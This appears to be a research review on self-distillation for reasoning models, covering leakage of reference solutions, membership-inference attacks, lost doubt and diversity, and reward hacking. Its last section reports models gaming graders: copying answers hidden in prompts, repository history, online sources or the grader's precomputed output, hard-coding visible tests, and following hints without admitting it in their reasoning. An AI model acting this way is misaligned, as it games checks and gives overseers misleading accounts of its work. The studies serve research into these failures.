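The next premise is that this floor does no harm on average. It doesn't depend on the student's weights, so it adds nothing to the gradient averaged over all the solutions a problem might have. That average gradient moves the student towards the averaged teacher.

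But each update uses particular solutions, and their gradients contain something extra. Let π̄_T be the averaged teacher. For a single solution z, leaving out x and the text so far, the gradient is

$$g(z)=-\sum_v\bar\pi_T(v)\,\nabla\log\pi(v)\;-\;\sum_v\big[\pi_T(v\mid z)-\bar\pi_T(v)\big]\nabla\log\pi(v).$$

The first sum moves the student towards the averaged teacher. The second is the deviation from that average caused by this solution, and it averages to zero over z. In the earlier example, where solutions call the unknown x or n, suppose that each letter is equally common and that the teacher gives the letter in its solution a probability of 0.9. A student that gives each letter 0.5 already matches the average, but a solution that uses x still raises the score for x in proportion to 0.4, and a solution that uses n lowers it by the same amount.

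Early in training, the student is far from the averaged teacher and the useful part of the gradient dominates, so accuracy rises. As the student gets closer, the useful part shrinks but the deviations stay as large. Yang and colleagues argue that the deviations don't cancel out in practice, because each update changes the weights from which the next one starts. They conclude that over many updates the deviations push the student towards storing associations between problems and their solutions, and it begins to leak.

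They add that sharing weights between the student and teacher makes this worse. Whatever helps the student predict solutions also helps the teacher use them, so the teacher's predictions depend more on z and the deviations grow. Freezing the teacher prevents this feedback but limits the student to what it can learn from the averaged teacher. In their experiments, they copied the student's current weights to the teacher every ten steps.

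The explanation fits the early peak in accuracy and the divergence that stops falling, but it fits the comparison of variants less well. Yang and colleagues relate leakage to the number of tokens through which z can affect the gradient. By that measure, full OPSD should leak most, but the variant that uses only the teacher's top token leaked most. They attribute this to more concentrated privileged information. That is possible, but then the number of tokens doesn't predict how the variants rank by leakage.

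### Does noise become leakage?

The step from deviations to stored solutions is the weakest in the argument. Deviations that average to zero push the weights in varying directions, which can make training unstable but doesn't explain why the weights would store solutions in particular.

Ordinary fine-tuning has the same kind of noise. A prompt never fully determines the text that follows it, so the gradient from each text deviates from the average no matter how well the model has learned. If these deviations were enough to cause leakage, every fine-tuned model should show it.

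Yang and colleagues argue that the drift occurs because weights that encode links between problems and solutions give a lower loss later, so training tends to keep them. But if training consistently favored storing solutions, that effect would appear in the average gradient, which they describe as harmless.

Storing solutions can lower the training loss if the same problem comes back with the same solution. The loss floor depends on a problem having many possible solutions, but the training set pairs each problem with one. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that the student still can't work out which solution it is. That is true the first time a problem appears, but after several passes a large enough model can learn the pairing, and its training loss can fall below the supposed floor. The average gradient over the training set then points towards memorisation, even without accumulated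 noise.

However, repetition is unlikely to explain the leakage they measured. With the batch size of 256 in their main experiments, 100 steps use about 25,600 problems from a training set of 123,000, so few problems, if any, would have come up twice.

### Phrases that survive averaging

A simpler explanation is that the student learns exactly what it should learn from the averaged teacher. Every teacher prompt in OPSD contains a reference solution, whatever the problem. Suppose that at some point in an answer the teacher begins to cite the solution with probability q, regardless of what the solution says. The average is then

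$$\bar\pi_T(\text{cite})=\sum_z p(z)\,q=q.$$

A student that matches the averaged teacher perfectly will also cite a solution with probability q. The phrase doesn't depend on z, so it adds nothing to the mutual information or to the deviations. Even a small q would be noticeable in a long answer. If the teacher has a 5 per cent chance of citing the solution at each of 20 places, the student would do so at least once in 64 per cent of answers.

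*iSDFT* (2026) makes the underlying point that, for any text the student has written so far, it best meets SDFT's training objective by matching the teacher's complete distribution, including its habits of speech. Yang and colleagues also say in an appendix that OPSD pushes the student to adopt phrases such as "according to the hint", even though they add nothing to the reasoning. This could happen even if their main explanation were wrong.

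Shared phrases also account for several of the other results:

- Students leaked on new problems. They couldn't have stored solutions to problems that weren't in their training data, but they could have learned a general habit of citing one.
- Shenfeld and colleagues suppressed the openings by ignoring a few tokens, without reducing accuracy. This would be surprising if the phrases were a sign of solutions stored throughout the answer.
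- Keeping only the teacher's top token can make leakage worse. If "reference" is the most likely next word with a probability of 0.6, this variant trains the student as if the probability were 1.
- Restricting the target to the student's top token should reduce leakage, because a student that rarely cites a solution gets little encouragement to start.

Leakage would also rise steadily over 100 steps if the student were still approaching the teacher's rate. When the teacher is regularly updated with the student's weights, its own rate may rise too, since it inherits any habit the student has picked up. With a frozen teacher, leakage should level off. Yang and colleagues' explanation does not imply such a limit, so a long run with a frozen teacher would help distinguish the two explanations. Another test is to give the teacher solutions to unrelated problems under the same heading. If the student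 still cited a reference solution, the content of the solution could not be the cause.

A phrase copied from the teacher can still damage the student's reasoning. After writing "the reference solution says", the teacher can finish the sentence from its prompt, but the student has to guess, and then treats its guess as evidence. Ortega and colleagues described this kind of self-delusion, and the invented "No" in the example about prices is a case of it.

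It is less clear that leakage caused the fall in accuracy, because both were measured over the same steps and neither was varied independently of the other. Zhao and colleagues also report that performance can collapse after 100 steps, even with a frozen teacher. Students may lose accuracy for other reasons, such as learning to check their work less.

### Memorised answers

A student could also memorize the solutions, since an informed teacher can pass on specific facts. In one experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues used SDFT to teach a model facts from articles about natural disasters in 2025, which happened after its training data ended. Before training, the model answered none of the questions about them completely correctly. After SDFT, it answered 89 per cent completely correctly without the articles in its prompt, compared with 80 per cent after supervised fine-tuning. On questions that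 used the facts only indirectly, such as which countries needed international aid that year, it scored 98 per cent after SDFT and 80 per cent after fine-tuning.

The same ability is a problem when the privileged information is an answer key, because a trained model might do well on the problems it has practised by recalling their answers. It could do this without writing phrases like "the reference solution says", and a model that writes such a phrase on every problem may not have stored any answers.

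In *Leaky Students*, Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026) used membership inference to look for traces of individual training examples. The attacker already has a problem and its reference answer, and tries to work out whether they were in the training data. The study covered 15 trained models in mathematics, medicine and programming. In most of the experiments, the teacher was a larger model that also saw the reference answer, so those experiments were not self-distillation.

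The obvious way to test whether an example was in the student's training data is to check whether the student assigns its reference answer an unusually high probability. This test's AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen training example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen outside example, was only 0.50 to 0.56, where 0.5 is guessing.

Their own attack looks at text that the trained model writes. The attacker samples eight answers from the model and trains eight comparison models on similar data without the example in question. For each token in an answer, the attacker computes

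$$d_n=\log p_{\text{student}}(y_n\mid x,y_{<n})-\max_k\log p_k(y_n\mid x,y_{<n}),$$

where k runs over the comparison models. A positive value means that the student finds the token more likely than any of them does. The score is the average of these differences, with negative ones multiplied by 0.04. Comparing the student with other trained models matters because practice on any mathematics makes many mathematical phrases more likely.

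The attack reached an average AUROC of 0.875, while the strongest earlier method for each model averaged 0.614. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1 per cent of outside examples, the attack identified between 21 and 74 per cent of the training examples, depending on the model. The evidence was sparse, with only 7 per cent of tokens in one mathematics model having a positive difference.

Lu and colleagues also tested a self-distilled Qwen3-1.7B, whose teacher was a frozen copy of the starting model that was given the reference answer. The attack worked less well on this model than on the student of a larger teacher at every point they tested, but it improved on both as training went on. Self-distilled students therefore retain traces of particular examples.

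Those traces may not be answers. The training examples differ from the outside ones both because the student has practised on them and because its teacher has seen their solutions. Practice alone could change how the student writes about a problem. Isolating the effect of the solutions would require a second student that practised on the same problems with a teacher that hadn't seen the solutions. The attack also worked almost as well when the attacker left the reference answer out of the sampling prompt, with an AUROC of 0.880 instead of 0.916 on one model.

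The near-random result for reference answers is evidence against word-for-word memorisation of whole solutions. It doesn't rule out that the student memorised final answers, because a few tokens at the end barely affect the average over a long solution. A more direct check would compare the student's accuracy on problems it practised on with its accuracy on the same problems with the numbers changed.

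Repetition probably matters here. The mathematics models in this study trained on only 512 problems, for 126 steps of 32 problems each, so they saw each problem about eight times. Yang and colleagues' model probably saw hardly any problem twice in 100 steps, yet it was already citing reference solutions.

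## Whether informed teachers suppress doubt and checking

A teacher model that can see the answer has little reason to hesitate and never needs to do the extra work of checking. A student trained on its reasoning, or on its token-by-token advice, may pick up the teacher's confidence without learning the checks that would justify it.

Language models have trained on such reasoning since at least 2022, when Eric Zelikman and colleagues published STaR, the Self-Taught Reasoner. In STaR, a model writes a short rationale and an answer for each problem, then trains on the rationales that reach the right answer. When the model fails, it receives the correct answer as a hint and writes a rationale for it. It then trains on that rationale with the hint removed. On a set of commonsense questions, adding these hinted rationales raised accuracy from 68.8 to 72.5 per cent. But the rationales were only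 a few sentences long, so there was little checking for the hints to suppress. Thinking models, which write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, rely much more on noticing a mistake and trying something else.

### Reasoning written with the solution in view

In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured how much doubt a model expresses when its prompt contains help. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a thinking model, 100 mathematics problems that it solved in one to four of eight attempts. They varied the kind of help and counted how many times its answers used ten words that often signal doubt, such as "wait", "perhaps" and "check". The last column of the table shows these counts divided by answer length.

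| Help in the prompt | Correct answers | Mean length in tokens | Doubt markers per answer | Markers per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| Final write-up of a solution, without the reasoning behind it | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| An answer the model wrote earlier with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| Full solution, including the reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

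With the full solution, the model expressed less doubt, even after accounting for its shorter answers. The result for the write-up is harder to reconcile with the simplest version of the argument. A write-up normally ends with the answer, yet the model hesitated almost as often with it as with no help. Its doubts largely disappeared only when it had a complete chain of reasoning to follow.

To test whether the missing doubt matters, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of the same model, one on 800 correct answers it had written without help and the other on 800 it had written with the full solution in view. The table shows each copy's accuracy on four mathematics tests.

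| Training data | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.79 | 37.92 | 89.06 | 92.19 |
| Answers written without help | 51.04 | 40.00 | 87.66 | 90.93 |
| Answers written with the solution | 20.21 | 12.71 | 57.03 | 65.52 |

Every answer in both training sets was correct, so wrong answers can't explain the damage. But the answers written by a model that could see the solution were about a sixth as long as the others, and they may skip steps that the model could read in its prompt. A model trained on short answers learns to write short answers. Training on equally short answers written without the solution would have separated the effect of removing doubt from that of shortening the answers.

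Kim and colleagues also penalised the markers directly, in a run of GRPO with no informed teacher. They changed each marker's credit from its usual value, A, to

$$\tilde A=\min(A,\,-0.5),$$

so training discouraged these words even in correct answers. The model's answers became shorter and its accuracy fell, though less than it did under self-distillation. Kim and colleagues suggest that the effect was weaker because their list misses some ways of expressing doubt.

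This is good evidence that discouraging such words can damage a model, but not that self-distillation does its damage the same way. A penalty on "wait" also discourages whatever usually follows it, such as a second calculation, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the word itself helps the model.

### Damage to thinking models

The same researchers then trained models with SDPO on about 14,000 mathematics problems, giving the teacher a full solution. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B lost about 40 per cent of its accuracy on AIME 2024, while GRPO raised its accuracy slightly, from 54.7 to 56.0. Showing the teacher only the write-up reduced the drop in accuracy. Updating the teacher with the student's weights, even slowly, increased the drop, probably because the student's growing confidence carried over to the teacher.

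These results seem to conflict with SDPO's success in chemistry, where answers became both shorter and better. Kim and colleagues point out that the chemistry questions came in only six main types. They argue that doubt is mostly unnecessary on familiar problems but helps on unfamiliar ones. When they trained on 128 mathematics problems or fewer, SDPO quickly did well on those problems while making answers up to eight times shorter. With 512 problems, it fell behind GRPO.

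Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* when they tested SDPO-trained models outside their training subject. After training on chemistry with SDPO, Qwen3-8B scored 77.7 per cent in that subject, compared with 68.9 with GRPO. But its average in three other sciences and tool use fell by 16.6 points, while GRPO raised that average by 1.6. Training with SDPO on biology, physics or materials science also lowered the average outside the training subject.

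Adhinarta and colleagues also re-examined SDPO's lead over GRPO on LiveCodeBench. The original experiment used the same programming problems for training and testing, holding back only some of the test cases for each. They instead trained on half the problems and tested on the other half. On the new problems, GRPO raised three models' scores by 2.6 to 4.9 points, while SDPO lowered them by 0.5 to 9.9 points.

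Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, studied thinking models more widely. They trained five models by OPSD on 15,000 problems with worked solutions, then tested them on three competitions with 30 problems each. The scores are avg@16, the average success rate over 16 attempts at each problem.

| Model | Before OPSD | After OPSD | Relative change |
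|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.2 | 30.8 | −17% |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1 | 53.4 | −10% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.5 | 57.8 | −9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | 72.0 | 68.3 | −5% |
| OLMo-7B-Think | 61.2 | 60.4 | −1% |

The damage appeared only when the token limit was high. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens per answer, the trained models did as well as the originals or better. With a limit of 32,000 or more, they did no better than the originals and often worse, because the originals made better use of the extra tokens.

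Kaur and colleagues tested whether the 4,096-token limit on training attempts could explain this by training Qwen3-1.7B with a larger teacher under the same limit. The student's average rose from 37.2 to 39.2 when the teacher saw only the problem, but fell to 35.0 when the teacher also saw the solution. This is the most direct evidence that extra information in the teacher's prompt can do harm. However, the experiment compares a correct solution only with no extra text, so it doesn't show whether the harm depends on the text being a solution to that problem.

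The researchers looked for the cause at points where the reasoning could branch. They counted a position as a fork if the teacher gave its most likely next token a probability below 0.25. In text from Qwen3-4B in thinking mode, giving the teacher the full solution reduced the median share of forks from 8.3 to 3.5 per cent. In text from a related instruction-tuned model, which answers without long reasoning, the share stayed near 6 per cent. In one attempt that reached the right answer, the informed teacher gave the word "but" a probability about 300,000 times lower than the student did.

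The trained students changed much less than these figures suggest. Words for verifying fell from 1.63 to 1.35 per 1,000 tokens, words for backtracking from 6.45 to 6.29, and hedges from 3.79 to 3.62. Such small changes alone seem unlikely to make a model lose a tenth of its accuracy. Kaur and colleagues say they have not established the cause.

They also report that OPSD helps instruction-tuned models more reliably, but the evidence is weak. After training on Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, two instruction-tuned models each gained 0.6 points. Of two thinking models, one lost 1.1 points, but the other gained 1.6, more than either instruction-tuned model. A comparison within one model is more convincing. Qwen3-4B can reason at length in its thinking mode or answer directly without it. Its score in thinking mode fell from 59.1 to 53.2 after OPSD used its thinking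 text, but was nearly unchanged at 59.0 after OPSD used its direct answers.

### Fewer routes to a correct answer

A model can also become more accurate on average while finding fewer ways to solve a problem. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, studied this when the teacher sees a correct demonstration, usually another of the student's own attempts. Let π₀ be the starting model, y a complete answer and z the demonstration. The boost that demonstrations give to an answer, averaged over z, is

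$$B(y)=\mathbb E_z\big[\log\pi_0(y\mid x,z)-\log\pi_0(y\mid x)\big].$$

With reverse KL and a penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting model, the best student is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{C}\;e^{B(y)/(1+\beta)}\;\pi_0(y\mid x),$$

where C makes the probabilities add up to 1. Reinforcement learning has the reward in place of B(y), so it favours all correct answers equally and leaves their relative probabilities unchanged.

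Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra 60 per cent of the time and by geometry 40 per cent, both methods always work, and seeing one method multiplies the teacher's odds of using it by six. The teacher uses algebra 90 per cent of the time after an algebraic demonstration and 20 per cent of the time after a geometric one. Since algebraic demonstrations are more common, the best student at β = 0 uses algebra 68 per cent of the time. If that student becomes the teacher and supplies the demonstrations, the share rises to 80 per cent, and to 92 per cent one round later. With forward KL, the share would rise only to 62 per cent in the first round, because the student would match the teacher's ordinary average.

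Nicolicioiu and colleagues tested this on a task in which Qwen3-1.7B had to find a path through a network of named things, such as birds or fruits. Several routes, some shorter than others, reached a target. The self-distilled model did well on single attempts, but further attempts solved few new problems, and it used fewer kinds of route than the model trained with GRPO. In a harder test, the researchers blocked the routes to one of the two targets, and the self-distilled model solved no problems.

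Its results on science questions were less extreme. For Qwen3-8B, Robert and Qader give 73.4 per cent on single attempts and 78.5 per cent on pass@16, the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts. The comparison figures, 71.9 and 83.6, are more likely GRPO's, although Robert and Qader treat them as scores from before self-distillation. Adhinarta and colleagues measured an average of only about 48 per cent for the untrained model across the same benchmark's four subjects (biology, chemistry, physics and materials science). They also found that SDPO produced fewer distinct programs per training problem than GRPO.

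Part of this loss comes from the training method. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) reports chemistry experiments in which entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, collapsed with reverse KL. It also collapsed when the teacher always had the student's latest weights. Using a running average of those weights for the teacher prevented the collapse. But entropy is an imperfect guide to diversity. Robert and Qader note that the self-distilled Qwen3-8B had higher entropy than the GRPO model, even though extra attempts helped it less.

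Students trained with ordinary on-policy distillation can also lose diversity. In *Influence-Directed Distillation* (2026), such students improved on single attempts but fell well behind their larger teacher on pass@16. Privileged demonstrations can make the problem worse, as the algebra example shows, but lost diversity alone is not evidence that a student learned from an answer key.

### Gains that don't need the solution

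In OPSD, the teacher often differs from the student in two ways. In the original experiments, the student answered directly, while the teacher saw the solution and ran in thinking mode. A student could therefore improve by becoming more like a thinking model, regardless of the solution's content.

*Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by varying the modes. The teacher always had the full solution. Each row below averages results from Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, tested with eight attempts at each problem from four competitions.

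| Student's mode in training | Teacher's mode | Mode in the test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking | Thinking | Thinking | 53.5 | 50.7 | +18% |
| Thinking | Direct | Thinking | 53.5 | 36.6 | −26% |
| Direct | Thinking | Thinking | 53.5 | 56.2 | +8% |
| Direct | Thinking | Direct | 15.8 | 19.6 | +155% |
| Direct | Direct | Direct | 15.8 | 15.2 | +144% |

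By far the largest loss, 16.9 points, came from a teacher in direct mode scoring a student in thinking mode. Such a teacher would discourage long reasoning even if it had never seen a solution. The gains came from the opposite pairing, and they mostly remained when Li and colleagues removed the solution from the teacher's prompt. Without the solution, the average in thinking mode was 55.4, compared with 56.2 with it and 53.5 before training. They did not run this control for the pairing that caused the largest loss, so how much the solution contributed to that loss is unknown.

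In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) asked how much a solution adds to such gains. For each of 5,319 problems, they prepared six kinds of help that contained the same correct answer but different amounts of reasoning. Qwen3-1.7B answered directly while learning from a teacher in thinking mode, and was then tested in thinking mode on 384 new problems. The table gives its improvement after 100 training steps.

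| What the teacher saw besides the problem | Mean length in tokens | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1.80 |
| Another problem's answer | 13 | 1.67 |
| Correct answer only | 13 | 2.41 |
| Central idea | 76 | 2.15 |
| Key steps | 284 | 2.80 |
| Polished solution | 526 | 3.10 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 841 | 2.54 |
| Complete reasoning | 4,916 | 2.38 |

More than half of the best gain came without any help. The polished solution added 1.3 points, but that difference was no longer statistically significant once Zhang and colleagues corrected for making six comparisons. On three outside competitions, the average gain after 50 steps was 4.1 points without help, 4.9 with the polished solution and 2.3 with the complete reasoning.

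The content still had some effect. Replacing the polished solution with one of similar length from another problem lowered accuracy by about two points, and so did replacing the key steps, although each comparison rests on one training run. In another model, SmolLM3-3B, training with the complete reasoning raised accuracy by two points after 50 training steps. By step 100, every version had fallen below its starting accuracy, but the one trained with complete reasoning had lost less than those trained with the answer alone or no help.

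Shrestha and Tessier (2026), in *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, found stronger evidence that the right solution is unnecessary. They trained Qwen3-8B on 10,000 mathematics problems and tested it on four benchmarks, always in direct mode.

| Teacher's mode | What the teacher saw besides the problem | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | | 35.6 |
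| Direct | Correct solution | 59.5 |
| Direct | Another problem's solution | 67.6 |
| Thinking | Correct solution | 59.4 |
| Thinking | Nothing | 60.3 |

When the teacher was in direct mode, it initially differed from the student only in the extra text it was given, yet the solution to a different problem worked better than the correct solution. Shrestha and Tessier ran each condition only once, and the pattern did not hold everywhere. When the teacher was in thinking mode, the correct solution improved some competition scores for the smaller models. Li and colleagues found no gain when both student and teacher answered directly. Shrestha and Tessier let the student write up to four times as much per attempt and trained for 300 steps instead of 100, which may explain the difference.

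Adhinarta and colleagues argue that the solution hardly affects the teacher. In their example, a teacher in thinking mode assigned very similar probabilities to a student's tokens with and without the solution. But by one measure, Shrestha and Tessier attributed 46 per cent of the initial difference between teacher and student to the solution on their mathematics data, and 39 per cent on science. The solution can therefore change the teacher's probabilities considerably without making them more useful.

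### Does the harm need the right answer?

These controls mostly concern students that answer directly. The harm appears in students that reason at length, where the evidence is more consistent. Kim et al., Kaur et al., Li et al. and Zhang et al. all found that these students' average accuracy fell after self-distillation with a solution. Zhang et al. kept the teachers and the help from their successful runs and changed only the student's side, having it write long reasoning instead of direct answers. Gains turned into losses. This change also made the attempts longer and reduced the share of each attempt that the teacher scored, so the reasoning mode alone may not explain the losses.

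A control for the solution's effect has to give the teacher some other text in its place. With no added text, a teacher and student that are the same model in the same mode would have the same prompt and agree exactly, leaving the student nothing to learn. Li and colleagues therefore gave the teacher either the full solution, only the answer, or an unrelated problem with its solution, and kept teacher and student in the same mode. The table shows the average change across five models, three of them thinking models, and the final scores of two of the thinking models after training on attempts of up to 1,024 tokens.

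| What the teacher saw besides the problem | Average change, attempts up to 256 tokens | Average change, attempts up to 1,024 tokens | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo-3-7B-Think |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | | | 34.0 | 63.5 |
| Full solution | +0.9 | −1.0 | 35.3 | 58.8 |
| Unrelated problem and solution | −0.7 | −1.0 | 36.8 | 59.5 |
| Correct answer only | −3.7 | −5.0 | 35.1 | 57.6 |

OLMo-3-7B-Think lost 4.7 points when its teacher had the correct solution and 4.0 when its teacher had a solution to a different problem. A solution to a different problem doesn't give the teacher the answer, so most of the 4.7-point loss can't come from having the answer. The extra text may instead shift the teacher's style, since any polished solution is an example of confident writing.

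The answer alone gave the teacher the least information but did the most harm on average. Kaur and colleagues, however, found that an answer alone did less harm than a full solution. Together, these results don't support a simple rule that better-informed teachers do more harm.

Li and colleagues also gave the teacher wrong answers. On problems with whole-number answers, OLMo-3-7B-Think scored 57.4 after training with correct answers, and 58.9 and 56.9 with two sets of wrong ones. This is weaker evidence against the original argument than it looks, because the teacher's prompt described each answer as verified, and a model that treats a false answer as correct has as little reason to express doubt as one given the true answer. The unrelated solution is a better test because it gives the teacher no answer to rely on.

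Shorter reasoning can't be the general explanation either. In Kim and Kaur's experiments, students lost accuracy as their answers got shorter, but in Li and colleagues' runs, OLMo-3-7B-Think lost accuracy while its average answer grew from 18,700 to 21,700 tokens. Their other thinking models also tended to write more. Some of the longer attempts may never have reached an answer. Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell by 4.4 points, while the share of its answers in the required format fell by 10.7. The experiments used different divergences and limits on attempt length, and the choice of divergence strongly affected accuracy. Qwen3-4B lost 4.4 points with forward KL and 30.3 with reverse KL, while OLMo-3-7B-Think did better with reverse KL.

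The evidence that self-distillation does harm by suppressing doubt is stronger than the evidence that it does harm by shortening responses, but it is incomplete. Zhang and colleagues found that informed teachers discouraged words such as "wait" and "check" both when the student answered directly and when it thought at length, yet students improved in the first setting and got worse in the second. When the researchers stopped the loss from acting on these words, students used them almost exactly as often as before, and their accuracy didn't improve. However, the researchers tried this only with direct answers, where training was already helping. A much better test would be to make the same change in a thinking model that self-distillation had damaged.

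One intervention, *Steering the Teacher* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), did target thinking models. It adjusted the teacher's internal activations so that the teacher encouraged reconsideration and referred less to the solution. The resulting students reconsidered about as often as the original model and were more accurate than students of an ordinary informed teacher. This supports the idea that a teacher's confidence causes some of the damage. But the method also reduced leakage, so we can't credit the improvement to reconsideration alone. Steering each behaviour separately would show how much of the damage comes from lost checking. Comparing the results with a correct solution and an unrelated one in the teacher's prompt would test whether that damage depends on the teacher knowing the answer.

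## When the answer key is within the model's reach

In self-distillation, only the teacher reads the solution. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards usually has no such teacher, but the model itself can sometimes find the answer in its prompt, a test file, a web page or a code repository's history.

### Why reward favours lookup

Suppose a model can solve a certain kind of task unaided with probability p, and a share k of the tasks have an answer key within reach. The key is right with probability r. Looking for it costs a small amount ℓ, perhaps because it uses up some of the steps the model is allowed. A model that always derives its answers earns p on average. A model that looks first, copies any key it finds and otherwise derives the answer earns

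$$k\,r+(1-k)\,p-\ell .$$

Looking therefore pays whenever

$$k\,(r-p)>\ell .$$

If p = 0.4, r = 1 and ℓ = 0.01, looking for a key raises the average reward once more than about 1.7 per cent of tasks contain one. If 10 per cent do, a model that looks first averages 0.45 instead of 0.40. If none do, it averages 0.39. That loss is small only because the calculation assumes that the model can still derive answers as well as before. The calculation also ignores the length of derivations, which may run to thousands of tokens, so any limit on length makes copying more attractive.

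The way training assigns credit strengthens this incentive. *Maco-RL* (2026), which trains agents on software and office tasks, assigns credit much as GRPO does. Each of eight attempts is credited with its reward minus the average reward of the other seven. Suppose seven attempts to fix a difficult bug fail, and the eighth finds the fix and copies it. The eighth gets a credit of 1, the highest possible, and the others get −1/7 each. Training therefore reinforces copying most strongly on tasks that the model can't yet do. Once all eight attempts copy the fix, every credit is zero, so the model learns nothing more from the task, including how to fix the bug.

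A grader that checks only the final answer can't correct copying, because a copied answer and a derived one earn the same reward. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) similarly conjectures that guessing an answer and then checking whether it fits is a rational response to final-answer rewards, and suggests a controlled training experiment to test this. Researchers have already run experiments of this kind on models that look up the answer.

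### Planted cues

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues planted hints in multiple-choice questions and trained models with rewards for following them. The models learned to exploit the hints but rarely mentioned doing so in their reasoning.

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, used a less obvious cue. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 24,000 math problems and put the correct answer before each question, disguised as the problem's ID number. The model learned to copy this number and failed when the researchers removed it or replaced it with a wrong one, which meets both parts of the definition of copying used here.

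The model's written reasoning still looked like an attempt to solve the problem. One question asked how many ways there are to arrange seven books on a shelf under certain rules. The model wrote that 2! × 2! × 3! × 4 = 48. That product is 96, but the correct answer is 48, and the model had seen it in the prompt.

In a programming version, Wang and colleagues put the solution in the prompt, clearly labelled, and told the model not to cheat and to say so if it used the hint. Another language model then read the reasoning and tried to identify which answers depended on the hint. When it read Qwen2.5-3B's reasoning, its F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, stayed below 0.1 out of a possible 1.

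A model can benefit from following a cue that is sometimes wrong. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, gave a small model, Gemma3-1B-IT, arithmetic problems with a note saying what "a Stanford professor guessed". The guess was right 75 per cent of the time. By the formula above, any model that would get fewer than 75 per cent right alone scores higher by following it. The model's accuracy levelled off at about 75 per cent, the score it would get by always following the guess. As training went on, it followed wrong guesses much more often, but it seldom mentioned the guess in its reasoning.

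Jia and colleagues found that training without any cues can also make a model less likely to acknowledge using them. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ordinary mathematics problems and tested it on problems with wrong hints added. As training went on, the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint in a smaller share of the answers that followed one. The model had never earned reward for using a hint, so the drop can't be a learned habit of concealing hints. Training may have removed remarks that didn't improve the score. The result comes from one model, and the researchers did not establish the cause.

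In the most recent replication, *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with the same six types of hint as Chen, Benton and colleagues. Half the questions contained a hint to a wrong answer, and on those questions only the wrong answer earned reward. Models that often followed the hints did not consistently say so. The gap between following hints and mentioning them might have been larger if this model had not tended to mention hints even before training.

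Biddulph and Carroll also ran a version in which the model's weights stayed fixed and another language model rewrote the first model's instructions to increase the reward. The instructions that led to frequent hint-following usually described the strategy in plain language. In most of these runs, they had asked the rewriting model to look for exploits, so the results don't show how often it would have found one unprompted. But the results do show that the strategy is easy to put into words, even if a trained model leaves it out of its reasoning.

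The planted-cue experiments used cues that a model can exploit without written reasoning, because it only has to read a number from the prompt. METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models, studied clues to questions that models could not otherwise answer. When a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, that reasoning almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to notice. The models' failure to mention the planted cues is therefore weak evidence that a model could search a repository for a fix without its reasoning showing it.

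### Answer keys in software tasks

Many software tasks for AI agents come from real projects. SWE-bench, a widely used set, gives the agent a project as it was before its maintainers fixed a bug, and a description of that bug. The grader then runs tests on the agent's version. The maintainers have already published a fix, so every task has an answer key, and the people who prepare the tasks have to keep it out of the agent's reach.

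Repositories usually include a history of changes. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), on a model from Xiaomi, states that some official SWE-bench environments still contained changes made after the bug, which can reveal the fix. During reinforcement learning, models tended to earn reward by reading these changes. The researchers measured this in Qwen3-32B by counting commands that search the history, a rough measure because programmers also have legitimate reasons to consult it.

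*Maco-RL* reports the same behaviour in its early experiments, both in training and in tests. Some agents took the fix from the history, while others found a leftover copy of the finished code elsewhere in the environment. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, the AI company Poolside reports that after it cleaned up the local files, its agent started looking for the project and its solution online.

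*The Verification Horizon* (2026) distinguishes such lookups from tampering with the tests or the environment they run in. An agent that tampers with the grader doesn't need an answer at all. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports both behaviours in OpenAI's model o3. In one lookup, o3 was asked to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Its program found the correct output, which the grader had already calculated for comparison, and returned that instead of doing the calculation.

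METR detected cheating of either kind in 0.7 per cent of o3's runs on one large collection of tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, and it happened in every run of one RE-Bench task. METR suggests that this may be because the model could see the whole scoring program there, or because the tasks were harder. Both explanations fit the calculation above, since a visible grader raises the chance of finding a key, and a harder task lowers the reward for working without one.

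Visible tests are a partial answer key because they list some inputs and the outputs the grader expects. Jia and colleagues trained Gemma3-4B-IT to repair faulty programs, rewarding it only for passing tests it could see. It soon passed nearly all of them, but its success on hidden tests levelled off at about 32 per cent. Many of its programs were tables of the visible inputs and their expected outputs, and this strategy almost never appeared in its reasoning.

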